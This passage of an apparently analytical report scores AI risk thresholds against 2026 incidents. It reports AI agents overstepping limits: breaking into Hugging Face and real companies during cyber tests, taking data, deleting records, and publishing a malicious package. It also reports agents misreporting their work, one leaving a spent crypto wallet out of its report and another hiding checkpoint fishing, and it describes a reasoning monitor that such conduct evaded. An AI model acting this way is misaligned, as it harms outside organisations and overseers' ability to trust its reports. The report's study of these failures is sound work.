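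This effort didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the secret answer through an earlier cheat. They had read the published description of the test and expected the grader to reject that answer, but OpenAI's version didn't include the check that would have rejected it.

Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the break-in to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. They also attacked OpenAI's own research network until 19 July, and gained administrator control of a cluster there. A third model, from the same family as OpenAI's then-unreleased Astra, took part in that last stage. OpenAI says its customers'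 data was unaffected.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of AI-based monitoring, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Three days later, OpenAI received its decisive alert, which was about activity on its own network. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The company says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

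Outsiders have checked only part of this story. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July. Their agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach. We therefore have only OpenAI's word for the missed warnings and the attack on its network, although the company had little reason to invent them. Hugging Face's separate account supports the main facts about its own systems.

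### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. A further scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. In each, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. The models had their usual safety training but not the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's products.

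- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside organizations' systems after failing to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and user data, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter that company's database.
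- An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic initially described the three cases it knew about as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took those statements at face value.

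In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, editing the evidence the model saw. When the signs of a real internet connection were clearer, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were also much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

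Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The three incidents in the first report came from six runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs that Anthropic searched. That rate is a poor guide to what a model does when it has the opportunity to leave the exercise, since most runs probably gave it no reason to. Anthropic therefore built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be quite different.

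In 2024, Anthropic decided that the ability to work alone for several hours does not by itself call for stronger protection. The runs in these incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the three described in July used fairly basic hacking methods. This gives the stricter 2023 policy some support, because much of the damage resulted from the models' persistence and none of it from knowledge of weapons. But the models had also been told to hack, were accidentally connected to the internet and ran without product safeguards. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so the 2024 decision wasn't clearly wrong either.

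The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5, again running without cyber safeguards, took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Meta and Google

Irregular also ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models attacked real companies. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta confirmed its case on 5 August and blamed a configuration error. People familiar with the matter told The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the victim's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Meta declined to give more detail about what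 the model did, WUWM (2026) reported.

Google's case dates from May, but the company confirmed it only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Gemini entered the systems of three companies while looking for a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model apparently took no information.

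Google said that the intrusions caused no damage and that it did not regard them as misalignment (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Google may be right, since its model did stop. But Anthropic said something similar in July and changed its mind after two months of experiments, so a tester should record Google's judgement as the company's view and treat the question as unresolved.

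The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases shouldn't count as independent accidents, because they involved the same contractor, Irregular, and much the same mistake. They are more like one accidental experiment on several models. If Irregular had configured its tests properly, most of these cases would not have happened, even with the same models.

### Break-ins during ordinary tasks

In every case described so far, someone had asked a model to hack something, but OpenAI has since disclosed incidents in which the assigned task was harmless. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that models asked only to look up public data broke into the live systems behind it and took non-public records. Another model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

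OpenAI disclosed seven such incidents in October, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026). In September, the outlet's *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had bypassed the controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. No patient records were found among them.

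These cases did little known harm, but they are in one way more worrying than the Hugging Face attack, because a company can isolate its hacking tests but can't take the same precaution with every request for public data.

There may be many more incidents than OpenAI has disclosed. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November and alleged that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That figure is an allegation and may include incidents OpenAI has already disclosed, so adding it to the company's own count would be a mistake.

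### Criminals and governments

People have also deliberately used models to attack others. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again*, the group used Claude in roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments, and AI did up to 80–90% of the work. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI.

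This happened five months before OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity. By then, Google had announced only a warning level, and Anthropic had not declared that any model had crossed a hacking threshold. Whether the campaign counts as a miss for the companies' thresholds depends on their wording. OpenAI's original threshold required a model to develop attacks on hardened targets without human help, but people still did at least a tenth of the work in this campaign. A model can evidently be very useful to a skilled attacker before it reaches a threshold for acting alone.

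More cases have followed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, involving seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Google disrupted hackers who were using AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw.

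This record is biased towards models whose use somebody monitors. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude on its own service, but nobody has the same view of an open model running on an attacker's own computers. When Hugging Face first described its intruder, it could not tell whether the model behind it was hosted or open. Attacks with smaller, open models could therefore easily go unrecorded, and those are the attacks most likely to count as misses for a compute threshold.

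Restrictions on access distort the record in the other direction. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the first Mythos model so "strikingly capable" at hacking that it gave access only to a small group of trusted organizations. If criminals have done little with Mythos, that is stronger evidence of limited access than of limited capability. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead.

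### The events side by side

In the table, "reduced" means the model ran without some of the protections that come with the company's products. The fifth column covers only thresholds for hacking.

| Event | Model | Status | Safeguards | Cyber threshold declared beforehand? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, September 2025 | Claude | Released | Active, but attackers got past them | No | About 30 attacks |
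| Anthropic test, January 2026 | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Before release | Reduced | No | Break-ins at outside organizations |
| Anthropic test, reported July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Production model | Reduced | No | Data taken and records deleted at one company |
| Anthropic test, reported July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Production model | Reduced | No | 15 systems ran malicious code; one database entered |
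| Anthropic test, reported July 2026 | Research model | Internal | Reduced | No | One company's application entered |
| Google test, May 2026 | Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | Warning level, for earlier models | Three companies entered; no damage, according to Google |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI research model | Internal | Reduced | High, for an earlier model | 41 servers, four private code repositories, some data |
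| Hugging Face, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Released | Reduced | High, for an earlier model | About 5% of the activity in the same attack |
| UK government test, reported August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Production model | Reduced | No | Unauthorized actions on the internet |
| Meta test, reported August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Changes to one company's systems |
| Ordinary tasks, reported October 2026 | OpenAI models | Unclear | Unclear | High, for an earlier model | Non-public records and test currency taken |

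OpenAI's earlier model is GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated High as a precaution in February 2026. A tester should still check GPT-5.6 Sol's rating rather than assume that the earlier model's rating carried over. Anthropic's entries are "No" only because its policy has no cyber threshold.

The known harm is stolen data and credentials, some altered or deleted records, and a lot of cleanup work. That is far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe.

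### Whether the tests had given warning

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's first disclosure, argued that the exact details of the attack would have been hard to predict, but that the ability to carry out such an attack was no surprise.

The evidence came from several independent sources. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on web browsers, a Mythos model produced one attack that worked more reliably than the best earlier human attempts. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. In many of these results, the models combined several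 flaws to gain increasing access, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by the same author writing as abstatisticalconsulting, adds that the attack needed no jump beyond the known abilities of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly convincing, because the tests covered the same kind of work and one of the same models. But it is easy to pick out the right warnings after an event. A stricter check would list every cyber test published before July, including any that suggested the models were not ready.

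The warning also came late, because it came from tests of the finished models. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index, which combines cyber benchmarks, so forecasts based on their predecessors would have understated the danger. A company can catch such a jump with a threshold based on capability tests if it tests often enough, but not with one based on expected progress.

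Almost all of this evidence concerned the models' capabilities. Epoch AI mentions only one result that hinted at how they would behave. When the UK institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, the model tried to get into the testing system itself. OpenAI had similar hints from its own network in May and June.

Tests for this kind of behavior worked less well. Anthropic admits its pre-release checks did not warn of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

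### Able to, and doing it unasked

When a spy asks Claude to help break into a ministry, the danger depends on whether Claude can help and whether its safeguards stop it. If a model assigned to look up public statistics breaks into the database instead, the danger also depends on its propensity, meaning how likely it is to do this unasked. The incidents with Irregular's tests fall in between, because the models were told to attack, but those companies were not their assigned targets.

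Nearly all the thresholds were defined by what a model could do. OpenAI's cyber rating depends on the attacks a model can develop. The 2023 executive order named escape from human control as one of its three dangers, but it too described a model's abilities. Two later additions come closest to being exceptions: Anthropic's category for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and Google's category for models that hide their real aims.

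The Hugging Face attack is unusually good evidence of ability because it doesn't depend on the developer's own tests. The victim independently recorded the break-in, and the hardened systems involved weren't designed as a test. Models with the feared ability existed by July 2026, and a tester can count both GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model among them. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's agents had help from the other agents, so the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol could have carried it out alone.

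Propensity is harder to tie to a threshold because it can change while ability stays the same. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut the rate by more than a factor of 100. In the simulated replay, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, although Mythos 5.1 was among the strongest hackers the company had released. More training compute may well make a model better at hacking, but these results give no reason to expect it to make the model more reckless.

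Ability still matters, because a reckless model that can't hack will do little damage to a well-defended network. The main mistake in the thresholds was about where the danger would appear. Companies planned to test a model, decide whether it had crossed a threshold, and then protect the public from people who might misuse it. But at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the break-ins happened during the tests. OpenAI has now moved some of the protection to that earlier stage by requiring reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests.

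## Checking what the models did: biological weapons, persuasion and automated AI research

The evidence on these three dangers is thinner than the record of computer intrusions. It comes mostly from experiments and from measurements inside AI companies, so it is much more about what models can do than about the harm they have caused.

### Novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, AI models began to beat specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But laboratory work also takes manual skill, and nobody knew whether a beginner could use good answers to carry out experiments successfully.

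The largest test of this is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that does not cause disease. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

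Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference means very little. The 95% confidence interval includes effects ranging from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate with AI to a success rate 2.6 times as high.

Other results slightly favored the AI group. It did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through each procedure before getting stuck.

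Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and AI users' confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

The trial was too small because the work was harder than anyone expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A separate panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

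The results were very different in a study of on-screen tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet attempted four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with AI beat them on three. Models working alone often did better than novices with AI, so the novices weren't making full use of the models.

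The two ratios measure different things, but they suggest that models help beginners much more with knowledge than with handling cells and equipment. A company that tests only written answers will probably overestimate what its model can do for a beginner. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, tested planning.

Opus 4 was also used in the laboratory trial, and GPT-5 was added partway through. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted stronger safeguards for these two models as a precaution, so the trial is a rare outside check on those decisions. It does not confirm that the models gave novices substantial help. It makes large average effects unlikely, but smaller effects remain possible. Because neither company specified how much help would cross its threshold, a tester should record both models as "uncertain".

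The trial is weaker evidence about newer models, because it ended a year before Anthropic declared that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. They tested beginners, whereas a group planning an attack might recruit a trained biologist. But they also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and let them do each step separately. A real attacker would have to find the materials and make the whole sequence work.

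### The search for real cases

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with an AI model's help. People planning other kinds of violence have consulted chatbots. Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a truck outside a hotel there in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. That attack involved conventional explosives, so it doesn't show that a model can help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

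Smaller or abandoned biological projects are much harder to rule out. Police and intelligence services keep many investigations secret, and a company can report only the misuse it notices. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of that name, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. The commentary links the gap to Anthropic's assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. A lack of detections during that period is therefore weak evidence that no misuse occurred.

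### Models trained on biological sequences

The executive order's lower threshold, 10^23 operations, applied to models trained mainly on DNA, proteins and similar data. Models above it can design working biological parts. In one scientifically useful and harmless example, ESM3 produced a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

The most relevant result so far came in September 2025, when researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models in the project, had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. This exclusion should count in a capability test because, unlike a filter added afterwards, it changes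 what the model itself can do.

The project also used Evo 1, which has 7 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training data. By the usual formula, its training took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the order's threshold. The threshold therefore does not neatly separate models that can help design a working virus from those that can't.

None of these results shows that a model trained with more than 10^23 operations can help someone make a weapon. On the public evidence, ESM3 and Evo 2 are provisional false alarms, though nobody would publish in full a test showing that they could help. MegaSyn proposed toxic molecules, but it doesn't help to judge the biological threshold, which would not have covered a chemistry model.

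RAND, an American research organization, points out that biological tools generally need an expert to run them, and that agents built on language models may reduce that need. A novice might then use a chatbot to operate a specialized model that neither the novice nor the chatbot could use to cause harm alone. Compute thresholds are applied to each model separately, so a tester could mark both models as harmless and miss the danger of combining them.

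### Political persuasion

Persuasion is much easier to study, because researchers can ask thousands of people for their opinions before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Each model argued for an assigned position on a political issue, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale.

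A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than a fixed message written by AI, making it 41% more persuasive. That works out to a shift of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference, raising its persuasive effect by up to 51%. With this training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. That model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the European threshold, so a compute threshold would be a poor way to identify persuasive models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

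*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on topics such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. People who talked with a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated, so a company that measures only attitudes can't use the results to predict what people will do.

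OpenAI's 2023 framework was the main early policy with a persuasion threshold. Its High rating was for a model that could change beliefs about as well as a "country-wide change agent", such as a high-quality political advertisement or a high-profile interview. Its Critical rating was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

Models may already have reached the High threshold if it is read literally. Studies of American campaign advertisements generally find very small effects, often below one percentage point on vote choice. But voters tend to hold firmer views about candidates than about the policy statements in these experiments, and advertisements reach people who never chose to watch them. The volunteers were paid to have a political argument with a chatbot, which few people would do otherwise. A fair test would compare real advertisements and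 chatbots in the same experiment. The results are far below the Critical threshold, since most people did not change their behavior and signing a petition takes almost no effort.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, before either set of experiments came out. The experiments found an effect large enough to matter in a close vote if a campaign could get many people into such conversations, but neither set measured a change in an election.

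### Automated AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often the company's agents completed staff-assigned research tasks without human help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

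Performance was also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that a person had already defined. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can also come up with the ideas. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked them to invent a better one, using 3,000 GPU-hours each. It then compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

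GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore that its method slowed training down. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still couldn't match it.

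These percentages come from one research problem and could look quite different on another, but a second study supports the same conclusion. In the case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computation to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

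Models can speed up research considerably without being able to do it alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. The group with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to make the progress that the other group made in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI.

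METR's assessment of Anthropic covers real research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. The estimated speed-up falls from roughly twofold to 1.4-fold if the analysis includes other companies' models.

Whether models have crossed a self-improvement threshold depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. The table applies the evidence to several companies' thresholds, including some they have since dropped. It uses OpenAI's task figures to test Anthropic's older thresholds, which Anthropic would not have done.

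| Threshold | Most relevant evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: passes half of a set of tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | Success on 46% of 2–4 hour tasks and 35% of 4–8 hour tasks | Probably |
| OpenAI, 2023, High: open-ended research that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Epoch AI's test and the two case studies | Not shown |
| Anthropic, March 2025: fully automates entry-level research | Failure on more than half of 2–4 hour tasks | No |
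| OpenAI, April 2025, High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Heavy use of agents, with uneven results | Arguable |
| Anthropic, 2026: dramatically speeds up AI progress | METR's estimate of about twofold | Disputed |
| Google: automates or greatly accelerates AI research | FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google lists both levels as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon | No, according to Google |

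The first answer is "probably" because Anthropic allowed ten tries at each task and required only one success. OpenAI's agents already completed close to half of their tasks without the extra tries, though staff had chosen tasks they thought suitable for agents.

The fourth is the hardest to judge. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the agents. The respondents evidently find the agents very useful. But a strong engineer would rarely fail at more than half of the short tasks a colleague gave them, and interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement.

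Crossing one of these thresholds doesn't mean that a catastrophe is close. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### What a missing catastrophe can show

No AI model has yet caused 50 deaths in a biological attack or escaped human control by improving itself. This is weak evidence that the thresholds were mistaken, because such catastrophes would be rare even if the fears behind the thresholds were justified.

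Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe is p each year, and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The probability of n years without one is (1 − p)^n:

| Yearly probability | One quiet year | Two quiet years | Three quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 63% | 37% | 14% | 5% |

At the usual 5% significance level, three years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities above about 63%. Two such years rule out probabilities above about 78%, and one year rules out those above 95%. A 10% yearly chance of a catastrophe would be alarming, but three years without one would be the most likely outcome.

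If a regulator thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, three years without an incident should lower the probability that it is 10% from 50% to about 43%. The chance of three such years is 0.97 if the yearly risk is 1% and 0.73 if it is 10%, so the new probability is 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.97).

Smaller differences in risk are almost impossible to detect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future version of the laboratory trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If yearly risks of 1% and 2% seemed equally plausible at first, it would take almost 300 years without an outbreak to make the lower figure 20 times as likely as the higher one.

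The table overstates the real evidence because it assumes that an attack would happen at once and that everyone would hear about it. A weapons project can take years. If someone had begun a two-year project with Claude Opus 4 on the day of its release in May 2025, the result would not appear until May 2027, so we can't infer anything about projects of that length from the lack of known attacks since the release.

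Some attacks also go unrecognized. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning, and investigators took about a year to establish that it was an attack. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo released a harmless strain of anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, and no one identified what had happened until years later. If the yearly probability of an event is 30% but only half of such events become public, the chance of three years with no publicly known event rises from 34% to 61%.

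The risk is unlikely to stay constant. Models in 2026 are much more capable than those of 2023, so a lack of incidents in 2023 is weak evidence about the risk from current models.

Arrests, foiled plots and requests blocked by companies are more common than catastrophes, so a tester can learn more from them in a few years, provided that somebody publishes them. Suppose that one serious attempt in 20 ends in catastrophe. A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would then mean roughly a 20% chance of a serious attempt each year. The probability of three years without any attempt would be about 51%, compared with 97% for three years without a catastrophe.

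## Scoring the thresholds

The choice of models can make a threshold look good or bad, so a tester should settle on a selection rule and a definition of danger before counting anything. The table below combines the ten models from the earlier compute record with the eight identifiable models that broke into an outside organization's systems in 2026 without a person directing the attack. Outsiders have at least a rough compute estimate for each of the first ten, but no company has published a figure for any of the other eight.

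The scores cover only hacking. There is no usable hit rate for weapons or biological models, because the evidence on weapons is "uncertain" for both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and the biological models above 10^23 are only provisionally counted as false alarms.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Crossing declared by the company | Unaided break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | None | None known |
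| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | None | None known |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | None | None known |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | None | None known |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | None | None known |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | None | None known |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | None | None known |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 | None | None known |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Known weapons, as a precaution | None known |
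| Grok-3 | 2.3 to 9.2 × 10^26 | None | None known |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Secret; perhaps below 10^26 | Known weapons, as a precaution | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Secret; perhaps below 10^26 | None for hacking | Reported July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Secret; perhaps above 10^26 | Known weapons | Reported July 2026 |
| Anthropic research model | Secret | None for hacking | Reported July 2026 |
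| Gemini (version unclear) | Secret | Cyber warning level, for earlier models | May 2026 |
| OpenAI research model | Secret | High in cyber, for an earlier model | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Secret | High in cyber, for an earlier model | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Secret | Unclear | Reported August 2026 |

Each "perhaps" is Vladimir Nesov's guess, not a measurement.

### Best and worst cases

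If the tester assumes nothing about the secret figures, the hit rate of either threshold could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Two assumptions narrow the range.

The safer assumption is that all eight models are above 10^25. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had each trained a model above that threshold by early 2025, and their spending has grown since. The assumption could still be wrong for one or two of the eight, because companies also build smaller models. The weaker assumption is that Nesov is right about the three Claude models. Under that assumption, the other five could be on either side of 10^26.

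Some break-ins needed much less skill than others, so the table also gives scores for a stricter definition, which requires evidence that a model can defeat a well-defended network. The four models that meet it are the two from the Hugging Face attack, Mythos 5, and the Anthropic research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

| Threshold | Definition of danger | Dangerous models above the line | Models above the line that were dangerous |
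|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Any unaided break-in | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 15–17 (47–53%) |
| 10^26 | Any unaided break-in | 1–6 of 8 (13–75%) | 25–86% |
| 10^25 | Can defeat a well-defended network | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 15–17 (24–27%) |
| 10^26 | Can defeat a well-defended network | 1–4 of 4 (25–100%) | 17–80% |

In the worst case for the 10^26 threshold, Mythos 5 is the only hit and GPT-4.5, Opus 4 and Grok-3 are false alarms, so one in four of the models above the threshold was dangerous. In the best case, there are six hits and Grok-3 is the only false alarm.

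On these figures, the European threshold probably covered every model known to have broken into a real organization, but it also produced many false alarms. The American threshold may have missed most of those models. It missed Opus 4.6 and 4.7 if they really used less than 10^26 operations. No model in the table supports Governor Newsom's warning about small, specialized models, though hardly anyone monitors what attackers do with small open models.

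The false alarm figures make both thresholds look better than they are, because the sample contains every known intruder but only a few of the models that did nothing. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, none of which is known to have carried out an unaided break-in. Adding the eight known intruders gives 8 dangerous models out of 41, or 20%. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026 is right, the share falls to about 10%. But many of those extra models may be just as capable as the eight and never had an accidental connection to the internet.

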